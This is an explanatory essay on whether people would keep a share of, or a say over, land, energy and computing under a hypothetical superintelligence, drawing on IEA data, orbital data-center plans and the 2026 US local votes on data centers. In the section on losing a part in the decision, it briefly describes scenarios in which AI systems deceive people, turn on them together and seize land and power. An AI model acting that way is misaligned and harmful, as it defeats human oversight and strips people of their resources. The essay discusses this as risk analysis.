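# Whether people would keep a stake or a voice in how land and computing are allocated under superintelligence

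## What it would mean for people to have a stake or a voice

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. It would presumably need a great deal of compute, which includes chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them. Its capability requirements are the resources it needs to keep or increase what it can do. These overlap with what people need from their habitat, which is the land, water, air, food supply and livable climate they depend on. If capability requirements ever came to determine how the world divides its land, energy and hardware, people might still have a stake, meaning a share of these resources, or a voice, meaning the power to change the division, or they might have both or neither.

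In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a visit to a data center the company was building in Abilene, Texas, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend (*#599*, 2025). It was to draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Von asked whether Altman knew where all this was going. Altman said he did not, but guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". He immediately added that they might go into space instead, but later said he expected them to be tiled across the Earth in the short term, and perhaps in the long term as well. The environmental magazine Grist quoted the guess and objected that it made this spread sound inevitable, when data centers spread because very rich companies choose to pay for them. The objection is fair, and it means that at least some people are still making the decision.

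Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI running on a continent-sized cluster of computers could be very powerful, and that he would welcome some agreement to restrain such systems. He also imagined a world in which every person has an AI that earns money for them, argues their case in politics and sends them a short report, which they read before telling the AI to carry on. Such a person may be rich, but Sutskever said the person "is no longer a participant" and called that a precarious place to be.

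### Stake and voice

A stake is a share of resources that people actually keep, whether or not they take part in deciding how those resources are allocated. A voice is the power to change an allocation decision, by vote, veto, price, contract or protest. Sutskever's bystander, who is well provided for, has a stake but little voice.

Someone who owns a house and votes in the town where it stands has both a stake and a voice in how the town's land is used. Animals in a nature reserve have only a stake. They keep the land as long as the people who set the boundary don't change it, and they can't influence that decision. A tenant may have only a voice. She can speak at a planning hearing and sometimes get the decision she wants, but her landlord can evict her a month later. A family that farms land without legal title, under a government that holds no elections, has neither once the government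 wants the valley for a reservoir.

Voice comes in degrees. A tenant has no voice in this sense if officials listen politely at a hearing and then do what they had already decided to do. Grist describes an August hearing at which the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously voted down a proposed data center, and residents who had lobbied for that result would have had a real voice. A stake without a voice lasts only as long as somebody else's policy. Sutskever made the same point to Patel about a generous income for everyone. It might work well in the short term, but political arrangements don't last indefinitely, and a person who has stopped taking part is badly placed when they change.

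Von asked Altman how people would get by if a few companies owned the AI, and Altman offered two guesses. One was that everybody might get free use of a very capable model and grow richer by using it, so that owning the computers would hardly matter. The other was that most of the value might go to the owners of the computers, and society would have to find a new way of sharing it. Free use would not give people a stake if the owner could withdraw it.

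For the second case, Altman floated what he called a crazy idea. Suppose the world's AI systems produce 20 quintillion tokens a year, a token being roughly a word of AI output. Twelve quintillion go to the market as usual, and everyone on Earth gets an equal share of the other eight to use, sell or pool with friends. Altman put each share at a trillion tokens, though eight quintillion divided among eight billion people is a billion each. The proposal does not depend on the figure. If it lasted, this arrangement would give people a real stake in compute but none in habitat. They would still have to get food and a place to live from whoever controls those, and how much their tokens bought would depend on what else the land could be used for.

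Altman also thought that a payout would not be enough. He told Von on This Past Weekend that people need to feel they have "a voice in governing the future", and that living on a dividend from AI would not be good for them. He said much less about how they would get that voice, mentioning ownership shares and people continuing to invent the culture while AI makes most of the scientific discoveries. Von asked him how ordinary people would vote on whether to keep AI going or stop it. Altman said he had no data, but bet that most ChatGPT users would vote to keep it going and most other people would vote to stop it. Von expected a majority for stopping or at least pausing. Neither man suggested holding a binding vote on the question, though that would be the plainest way to give people a voice.

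Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, also highlighted Altman's belief that people will go on seeing themselves as "the main characters", however much of their work AI takes over. Altman may well be right, and that feeling matters a lot for people's sense of purpose, which he was discussing. But it is neither a stake nor a voice, because people could feel that way while their share of the land shrank and nobody asked them about it.

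### Constraint and input

Whoever or whatever allocates land and computing can treat people's needs either as a constraint, which the allocation must satisfy no matter what could be gained by breaking it, or as an input, which other considerations can outweigh.

Suppose two families each have $4,000 a month to spend and pay $1,600 in rent. One has a rule that it stays housed. It pays the rent first, so even a very tempting offer can compete only for the remaining $2,400. The other family values housing highly but has no such rule. Each month it compares the rent with everything else the money could do and concludes that the rent is the best use of the $1,600. When a cousin offers a business investment that would triple the money, the second family gives up the flat, because it now has a better alternative, even though it values housing as much as before.

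A landlord could not have told from years of bank statements which family followed which rule, because the rules lead to different spending only when something valuable enough competes with the rent. People who share a planet with a superintelligence would face the same problem. If it treats them decently while land and power are plentiful, that is weak evidence about what it will do when they are scarce, since a system that merely weighs human needs against other uses would also treat people decently while there is enough for both.

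Constraints also have drawbacks. The family that never misses the rent may be unable to pay for an urgent operation, and a ban on building on farmland would keep out hospitals as well as data centers. A constraint also works only if someone keeps to it. Altman's eight quintillion tokens would be a constraint if no buyer could take them at any price. If a government reviewed the number every year against other uses of the same chips, the tokens would be an input, and the people who depended on them could lose some at any review.

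An AI that allocates land and computing could treat people's wishes as an input to weigh in its objective or as a constraint on what it may do. This distinction is separate from the one between having a stake and having a voice. The boundary of a nature reserve, for example, is a constraint that protects creatures with no voice. A public consultation usually makes people's wishes an input, while a veto makes them a constraint. The phrase "the AI takes human wishes into account" can describe either arrangement.

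### Two ways of losing a part in the decision

People could lose both their stake and their voice at once if they suddenly lost control of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual version of this scenario before arguing for a slower one. In the usual version, AI capabilities jump or several systems turn on people together, perhaps after a period of deception, and outmaneuver every human institution that might have stopped them. The systems would then take whatever sites and power stations they needed for their goals, and people would have nobody to appeal to. Many things would have to go wrong first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the route through catastrophe into steps and insists that each needs its own argument: a dangerous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilization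 suffers on a large scale, and recovery fails. Evidence that an AI system can do serious damage supports the early steps but leaves open whether the system could take and hold the world's land.

The slower route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces them in those systems, without a sudden takeover. Firms, ministries and households hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and institutions come to depend less on people's work. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth, and may even gain some, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. This is close to the life of Sutskever's bystander. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials, and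 they struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures. People can lose their voice long before they lose their stake, so the early part of this route is easy to mistake for prosperity.

Sienicki and Sienicki define "permanent human disempowerment" as a lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's course and any realistic means of regaining it. They note that people could suffer this while living in material comfort. Handing work to machines doesn't meet the definition if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. This gives a fairly practical test for land and compute. A city that lets an AI system plan its power grid still has a voice if the council can reject the plan and keep the power running. It has lost most of that voice if nobody else knows how to run the grid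 any more, even though the council's legal powers haven't changed.

### What the condition assumes and leaves open

All of this depends on resources being allocated according to what a superintelligence needs to be capable. That assumes that a superintelligence is possible, that it would need enough resources to conflict with other uses, and that whoever decides puts its needs first. Before a superintelligence exists, people decide how much land and power to give a system they hope to build, though most of them may have no part in the decision. Once it exists, it needs resources to stay capable or become more so, and it may make some or all of the decisions itself.

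The condition doesn't require the building to happen on Earth. Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's February 2026 prediction that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 30 to 36 months, because sunlight is more useful there and "You can't scale very much on earth." Musk has an interest in the forecast because his company SpaceX sells rocket launches, and Grist found that a data center in orbit still cost much more than one in Virginia. If he is right, pressure on habitat would ease, which would help protect people's stake. But their voice could suffer, because a company needs municipal permits to build on Earth, while in orbit there are no neighbors to complain, as the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon told the magazine.

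The condition also doesn't specify whose goals the system serves. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what people want, and "people" can mean everyone or the handful who own the hardware. A system that does exactly what its owners ask could give them all the say and everyone else a token allowance. Sutskever would rather build AI that cares about sentient life in general, and he expects such AI to be sentient itself. Patel replied that humans would then be a tiny fraction of sentient beings, because there would be trillions and eventually quadrillions of AIs. His reply is strong when applied to allocation. If every sentient being counted equally in dividing up land and electricity, human needs would carry very little weight, and the system could care sincerely about people and still give most of the world to computers.

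It is also uncertain how many such systems there would be, though Sutskever thinks it most likely that several will arrive at roughly the same time. A single system could spare people's land without the risk that a rival would take it. Several systems might check one another, or they might compete for the same land. Sutskever would like the power of the strongest system to be capped, though he told Patel that he was not sure how to do it.

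Finally, a superintelligence may no longer need people. Leverage is what people can withhold from an AI system, or the losses they can impose on it. Independence is the fraction of its output that the system could produce without human cooperation. The data center site in Abilene had some 5,000 construction workers in 2025, and construction would have stopped if they had all gone home. A superintelligence whose robots could build, power and repair its data centers would lose nothing from such a walkout.

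## How much land, energy and heat computing could claim

Computing does not yet use enough of the world's land or electricity to threaten people's habitat, except in a few places. Demand for computing would have to grow enormously to crowd people out.

### What data centers use today

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, publishes the standard estimates of data centers' electricity use. Data centers of all kinds consumed around 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Their consumption had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years. In 2025 it grew by 17%, to 485 TWh, and consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA.

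Data centers accounted for about 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in the world's electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. But in the United States, they contributed around half of the national increase.

The IEA's central projection for data center electricity use in 2030 was 950 TWh, around 3% of world electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Either figure implies growth of about 15% a year, a little slower than in 2025.

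Individual sites are growing faster than the total. A typical site run by a big cloud company uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to an IEA presentation (2025). The largest site then under construction would use as much as 2 million households, and the largest announced as much as 5 million. At about a kilowatt per household, those two would draw 2 and 5 gigawatts. Asianet Newsable reported that by September 2026 the IEA was tracking 93 purpose-built AI data centers with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, ten times as much as two years earlier. Once finished, these sites should reach about 50 gigawatts in total, an average of a little over half a gigawatt each.

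The computers on a one-gigawatt campus, the size of the one in Abilene, need very little room. By 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. If the campus runs on solar power, most of its land goes to the solar farm. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square meter of ground, averaged over day and night, the seasons and the gaps between panels, so one gigawatt takes about 100 square kilometers, nearly the area of the city of Paris. A gas or nuclear plant with the same output fits on a few square kilometers, not counting the wells or mines that supply it.

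Water use depends on the cooling system. Evaporating a liter of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If a one-gigawatt campus shed all its heat this way, it would use about 36 million liters a day, roughly what 120,000 Americans use at home. This is an upper limit, because operators can instead choose sealed loops and dry coolers, which consume hardly any water but generally need more electricity.

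### Counting the doublings

The world's data centers use 485 TWh a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 55 gigawatts, which is easier to compare with the planet's physical limits. Their capacity is more than twice that, about 120 gigawatts according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. Average use is far below capacity partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually.

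The number of doublings from 55 gigawatts to a larger figure is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The nearest of three useful thresholds is the world's current electricity use. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts this at 28,200 TWh in 2025, or 3.2 terawatts of continuous power (a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts). Using a later IEA estimate of 28,600 TWh, reported in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), barely changes the count.

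Another threshold is one watt of new heat for every square meter of the Earth's surface, which comes to 510 terawatts over 510 million square kilometers. A doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about four watts per square meter, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by around 3 °C. One watt would therefore add roughly three quarters of a degree, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

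The last threshold is covering all the world's land, including Antarctica, with solar farms. At 10 watts per square meter, its 149 million square kilometers would supply 1,490 terawatts.

| Threshold | Continuous power | Multiple of 2025 demand | Doublings | Years at 17% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present world electricity | 3.2 TW | 58 | 5.9 | 26 | 6 |
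| 1 watt of new heat per square meter of Earth | 510 TW | 9,200 | 13.2 | 58 | 13 |
| Solar farms on all land | 1,490 TW | 27,000 | 14.7 | 65 | 15 |

Years are counted from 2025. At 17% growth, demand doubles every 4.4 years (log 2 / log 1.17). The faster pace is for the largest AI clusters. The IEA found that the capacity of "AI factories", its name for cutting-edge data centers designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, a doubling time of just under a year.

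People would be in trouble well before growth reached the bottom row of the table. A tenth of the land is about as much as the world now uses for crops, and solar farms would cover that much after 11.4 doublings, which would take 50 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster. They would cover the remaining nine tenths in another 15 years at the slower rate, or a little over three at the faster. Solar farms would cover little of the land for most of the period and most of it in the last few doublings, because each doubling takes as much land as all the growth before it.

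Neither rate may continue, and there is good reason to doubt the faster one, which describes a new class of building that started from almost nothing. If all data centers doubled their consumption every year, they would use more than 15,000 TWh in 2030, about fifteen times what the IEA expects. The 17% rate is also from a single year, and sustaining it until 2090 would mean building, powering and paying for enough computing hardware to use 27,000 times as much energy. Human industry would probably run out of customers or materials first. But the IEA's projections assume that people build the power plants and chip factories. A superintelligence that directed robots to build them might move faster than human construction firms, so the right-hand column is hard to rule out entirely.

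### Why the source of the power matters

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. This heat adds to warming only if the energy would not have warmed the Earth anyway. Uranium left in the ground would have released its energy far too slowly to notice, so the heat from a nuclear plant is new. A typical plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt the computers receive adds about three watts of new heat. Data centers powered this way would reach the heat threshold after about 11.6 doublings rather than 13.2. Efficient gas plants release around two watts of heat for each watt of electricity, and they also emit carbon dioxide, which traps heat for centuries. If satellites beamed solar power down to data centers on the ground, every watt that arrived would be new heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet.

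A solar farm on the ground mostly uses energy that would have become heat anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of grass, which reflects about 20 and absorbs the rest. A panel in the same place reflects about 10 and turns 20 into electricity. All 90 watts that the panel absorbs end up as heat, either on the spot or in a data center, but the grass would have turned 80 of them into heat without it. The panel therefore adds 10 watts of heat for 20 watts of electricity, or half a watt for each one. Over dark seawater it would add almost none. Pale desert sand reflects more than grass, perhaps 35 watts out of 100, so covering it with panels adds about 25 watts of heat for the same 20 watts of electricity, or 1.25 watts for each one. That is slightly more than beamed power adds and less than half as much as nuclear.

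The heat threshold in the table assumes that each watt of electricity adds one watt of new heat. Solar farms on grassland would add half that, so they would cover about two thirds of all land before reaching the threshold. People would run out of room before the extra heat became their main worry.

For now, the climate effect of data centers comes from carbon dioxide. Mint, citing the IEA, reported that by 2030 gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centers in the United States, and coal about half in China. In the European Union, renewables should supply nearly 70% of data centers' electricity. The IEA projects that data-center emissions will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

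### Efficient chips, deserts and seas

Better hardware and software could push all these thresholds further away. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Efficiency may still have far to improve. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 55 gigawatts that data centers already use would power nearly three billion brains. If a superintelligence could run on hardware as efficient as the brain, it might never need more land than computing occupies now.

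So far, however, efficiency gains have not reduced total consumption. Using less energy per task allowed AI to expand into video generation, reasoning and work by agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Something similar could happen with a superintelligence if extra thinking always helped it, because more efficient chips would make each additional watt more valuable. For a fixed amount of computing, a tenfold gain in efficiency delays every threshold by 3.3 doublings, which is almost 15 years at the slower rate but just over three at the faster one.

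Deserts could absorb much of the growth in computing without taking farmland. A model can be trained far from its users, so a sunny site with a fiber-optic cable may be enough. Solar farms covering the whole Sahara, about 9 million square kilometers, would yield about 90 terawatts, or 28 times the world's present electricity use. At 17% annual growth, computing's demand would take 47 years to reach that level. But people live in the Sahara, and water for cooling is scarcer there than almost anywhere else.

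The seas offer more space and abundant cooling water, but shading large parts of them would starve the plankton that marine life depends on. Using all the oceans as well as the land would provide only 3.4 times the area of the land alone, enough for fewer than two doublings. The extra space would make a big difference only if demand eventually leveled off.

### Orbital data centers

Computers in orbit would use no land or water on the ground. Unlike power beamed to Earth, they would also leave their heat in space and send down only data. In *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, Ma (2026) reports Musk's claims that a solar panel in orbit has a five-to-one advantage over one on the ground and that utilities cannot build power plants fast enough for AI.

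SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026 for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centers, according to a public notice from the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite communications (FCC, 2026). The notice calls the project the "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system", and the company now calls it Starmind. The commission approved it on November 25, 2026, with conditions listed in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The authorization lapses unless one satellite is working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX must also submit a final debris plan before it puts any satellite above 600 kilometers. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the commission authorized only certain radio links for backup, tracking and emergency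 control. The commission did not certify that the computing would work or be profitable.

The first satellite design carries 120 kilowatts of computing and is wider than a Boeing 747, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million of them would provide 120 gigawatts, equal to the capacity of all data centers on Earth today. That would cover only about seven years of demand growth at 17% a year. At that rate, demand would reach nearly 580 gigawatts by 2040, and the full fleet would meet about a fifth of it.

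Launching the satellites looks like the hardest part. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that SpaceX has estimated its goal needs thousands of launches a year, while regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the large reusable rocket the plan relies on. Starship had reached orbit twice. To get from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 in the three years that the license allows, SpaceX would have to launch about 133,000 a year. At 145 flights a year, each rocket would need to carry more than 900 satellites, which is impossible because each satellite is wider than an airliner. At the 10,000 flights a year that Musk has proposed, each would carry about 13, but SpaceX would have to launch a rocket every 53 minutes. Its record for a full year was 165 launches. Musk answers that 20 to 30 Starships could manage it and that airlines handle far more traffic.

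Cooling computers in orbit is physically possible, but it adds to launch costs because SpaceX has to build, launch and maintain radiators as well as the computers. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate it. A surface at 60 °C gives off a little over 600 watts per square meter, so a panel that radiates from both sides needs about 100 square meters to get rid of 120 kilowatts, or somewhat more once the heat it receives from the Sun and the Earth is included. The US Government Accountability Office still listed heat as a significant challenge in April 2026, and Canales adds that chips will fail or age where nobody can easily replace them. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million working.

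Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He discloses that he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the commission to refuse the license, but SpaceX has not been much more confident with its investors. It warned them that its plans for orbital computing were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to Satellite Today (2026), though CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reported that it also told them deployment could begin as early as 2028. Rivals are at an even earlier stage. Google's test satellite, launched in October 2026, has 1,000 watts of solar power, a millionth of what Abilene was designed to draw.

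Orbit is getting crowded too. About 17,000 satellites now circle the Earth, and a collision between two of them can produce debris that destroys others. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) describes worries about collisions and about the view of the stars, in a proceeding that drew more than 1,500 public comments. Moving computing into orbit would reduce the demands on farmland and rivers, but it would also fill another space that people use.

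### Near and distant shortages

The shortages people could face in the next few years are mostly of equipment and grid connections. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centers, are waiting to connect to electricity grids, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect fairly soon, so much of this scarcity comes from how grids are managed. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, data-center plans far exceed the peak demand the grids can currently support, though the IEA does not expect developers to build them all.

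Local water supplies could also run short soon, and worldwide averages hide this. A data center campus that evaporates 36 million liters a day would barely affect a large river but could ruin a small aquifer. Electricity prices also depend on local conditions. According to the IEA, a new data center can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the cost of the grid. Water shortages and higher electricity prices help explain why residents oppose so many sites.

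Land and heat are distant problems at the growth the IEA projects. Either would become a worldwide limit only if data centers were thousands of times larger in total than today's. Their growth is currently held back partly by shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, advanced chip packaging, and memory chips, which the IEA expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. People who want lower electricity bills may reasonably want these shortages to end. A superintelligence that needed more compute would also have reason to end them, and doing so would bring the limits on land and heat closer.

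## Who decides where data centers and computing go today

No single authority decides where data centers go in the United States. A developer needs land, zoning approval, a grid connection, water and usually a tax agreement, and different people can refuse each one. In 2026 voters began to decide on data centers directly, and nearly everywhere they voted, they chose to restrict them. Far fewer people decide how the computers inside data centers are used.

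### From a field to a data center

Polaris Forge 2 is an AI campus under construction beside Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people ten miles from Fargo. It will cost $3 billion and draw 280 megawatts, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). Its developer, Applied Digital, builds data centers and leases them to larger technology companies.

The company planned its campus on a 900-acre plot. A private owner can sell or refuse to sell without the neighbors' consent. If a city owns the site, its council can refuse to sell. Ottawa, Kansas, agreed in December 2024 to sell land for a 300-acre data center. It extended the developer's deadlines several times, then ended the contract because the developer still hadn't submitted the required agreements, according to O'Shea Becker in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale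 data center ban*.

A city or county also decides what an owner may build. Harwood's council chose to rezone 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use in September 2025. At the start of December 2026, supervisors in Stafford County, Virginia, refused to change the county plan, rezone farmland or permit a substation for the proposed Potomac Creek data center. This was their first refusal since they began approving data centers in 2023, according to a local climate activist's account, *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (Eastland, 2026).

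A data center's electricity supply depends on the local utility, the state regulators who oversee its rates, and the grid operator that checks whether the lines can carry the load. American utilities generally have to serve customers in their territory, so they are more likely to impose conditions and delays than to refuse. Residents can object when regulators set rates, but they have no vote, and some may not want to object. In Callaway County, Missouri, for example, the head of the electric cooperative said its members, about 13,000 in all, would face smaller rate increases with a proposed data center than without it, according to KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026).

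A city water utility can refuse a connection or limit its size, and in many states an agency must approve large wells or river withdrawals. These powers give people little control over a building that uses hardly any water. Applied Digital claims that the Harwood campus will need only as much water as two households, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*, which notes that the company has an interest in the matter.

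Tax breaks are the easiest thing to refuse, but refusing them only makes a project less profitable and doesn't forbid it. North Dakota's legislature exempts the Harwood campus's computers and cooling equipment from the state's 5% sales tax. Callaway County's commissioners gave the developer Crusoe a partial abatement on personal property taxes in exchange for payments that the company estimates at almost $100 million over 25 years. The local school district supported the abatement only if it excluded real estate taxes.

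### The votes of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favored limits or new requirements in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) classified the measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
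| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Rezoning, permitted use or negotiating terms for a data center | 6 | Rejected |
| Non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for large projects (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

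Of the 41 measures in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), only 17 were full or partial bans, and no state as a whole voted on a ban. The article's headline wrongly said that all ten states had voted to ban data centers. Nine of the measures were non-binding, so residents could express an opinion but officials could ignore it.

Many of the partial bans apply only above 25 megawatts. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say this roughly separates what the public considers a normal data center from the huge campuses that AI companies want, though critics doubt the number has a clear technical basis. Ottawa's voters approved a ten-year ban of this kind with about 72% in favor. The capacity of Polaris Forge 2 would be eleven times that ban's limit.

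Other counts differ in the period they cover or the measures they include. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports the figure of 50 from a Ballotpedia tally of all 2026 ballots, including six measures that voters had decided before November 3 and three then scheduled for December. The figure of 45, from Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracks ballot measures, covers November 3 alone and presumably includes some measures that Ballotpedia left out. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describes 44 of the 45 as restrictions that voters approved, but on Ballotpedia's list almost a third of the industry's defeats were proposals in its favor that voters rejected.

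Towns where residents have organized a ballot campaign are not a random sample, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united the country is. Polls still show a large majority opposed. When Quinnipiac University polled voters in September, 72% were against having a data center built where they live, and an August survey by the energy news site Heatmap put opposition at 75%. According to Xataka, Heatmap's figures also show support falling from 43% in September 2025 to 21% about a year later.

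Some voters have gone further than restricting one project and banned data centers altogether. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters supported a citywide ban, according to a campaign group's list in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*. Voters in Urbana, Ohio, banned data centers and recalled their mayor on the same day, K99.1 FM's *ELECTION 2026* (2026) reported.

In December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). They voted on two ordinances that set up the financing, leases and payments in place of taxes, not on whether the project could go ahead, and construction had already begun. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) had reported in July that opposition started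 only after the developers began clearing trees.

Counting the two ordinances upheld in Clarksville, voters had favored limits in 46 of the 49 measures decided by December 1. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) listed two more votes due that month: one in Hollis, Maine, on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15 on a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (Bismarck Source, 2026) reported that more than 700 Mandan residents had petitioned for the vote after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project. Stark Power had not started building and still needed the city's approval, so Mandan's voters, unlike Clarksville's, were voting early enough to stop the project.

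Residents often have to fight to get a vote. A referendum lets voters veto something their representatives have enacted, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, but state law and city charters determine which decisions voters can veto. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March 2026 that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records both cases. Ottawa's residents had to sue their city to get their ban on the ballot, and a judge put it there less than a month before the election.

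### How Harwood got its data center

Applied Digital first considered Fargo for a data center, but objected to a franchise fee on its electricity. A company source told the blog watchingnd that the fee could cost up to $10 million a year (*Documents*). The blog also published letters it obtained through an open-records request. In one, the company complained that Fargo's commissioners had met behind closed doors a day after negotiating with it, and planned to annex the land by force. The company turned to Harwood. Fargo tried to annex an area that included the site, but gave up in December 2025.

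Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital. He did not regret it, because without it the data center would almost certainly have gone to Fargo and Harwood would have received no taxes, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian account of Business Insider's reporting.

The company announced its plans in August 2025. *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition* (McDonald, 2025) reports that more than 100 people came to the first public meeting on August 25. Hankey said then that the council would vote on September 2. The council approved the project in September, and construction began that month. Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, counted 21 days between the announcement and the start of construction. Local news reports suggest about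 four weeks, according to Xataka. Bloomberg's story, republished by The Straits Times as *US midterms*, says residents learned of the project only in September, but the August meeting contradicts this. Residents still had very little time to read the plans, hire an expert or organize.

Swartz and a group called Voices of Harwood then drafted an amendment to the town's charter. They needed 40 signatures to put it on the ballot and collected 91 in three days. The amendment would have required an independent professional review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the town could approve a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would not have affected Polaris Forge 2. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105 on November 3, 2026.

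Many headlines, including Rogelberg's (2026) *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, presented this as a vote for data centers. Hankey disputed this. He opposed the measure because it would have applied to other businesses and been expensive for such a small city. Nobody in Harwood could vote against the data center, so the result doesn't show that most people wanted it.

The regional chamber of commerce campaigned hard against the amendment, claiming that it would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000. Swartz spent his own money campaigning for it. He also complained about the town's ballot description, saying that "even I would've voted no" after reading it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that supporters blame much of the amendment's defeat on the campaign against it.

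Councilman Chris Higgins gave voters another reason to reject the amendment. He warned that if it passed, Applied Digital might try to de-annex its project, which would remove the site and its taxes from the city. Hankey expected $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 for each resident. That is a small sum for the company, roughly half a percent of one year's rent under a lease it had announced, worth about $5 billion over 15 years. The possibility of losing the taxes could still sway a town of 940 people, even though the amendment wouldn't have touched the company's existing project.

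Harwood's residents had a voice in November 2026 because they could have adopted the new rules. They had much less say in August 2025, when it would have mattered more. Their stake in the project is mainly the tax revenue, and Higgins thought they could lose even that.

### What can defeat a local vote

Harwood's amendment exempted the existing campus, and state law often protects such projects even without an exemption. A developer with vested rights can finish a project under the old rules. It usually gains these rights by obtaining permits and spending money in reliance on them, though in some states a complete application is enough. The lawyers in the National Law Review advise developers to check these protections for every pending application. They also note that limits on new construction could let the owners of data centers that already have approval and power charge higher rents.

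Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. American cities get their powers from their states, which can usually take them back. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing in the city in November 2014. The state outlawed such bans the following May, and Denton repealed its own in June. Other states could also override local bans on data centers if the bans began to threaten investment they wanted. But state governments can also be stricter than towns. Oregon has paused certain permits for data centers, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas in November 2026, has called for an immediate moratorium until the state regulates them more thoroughly.

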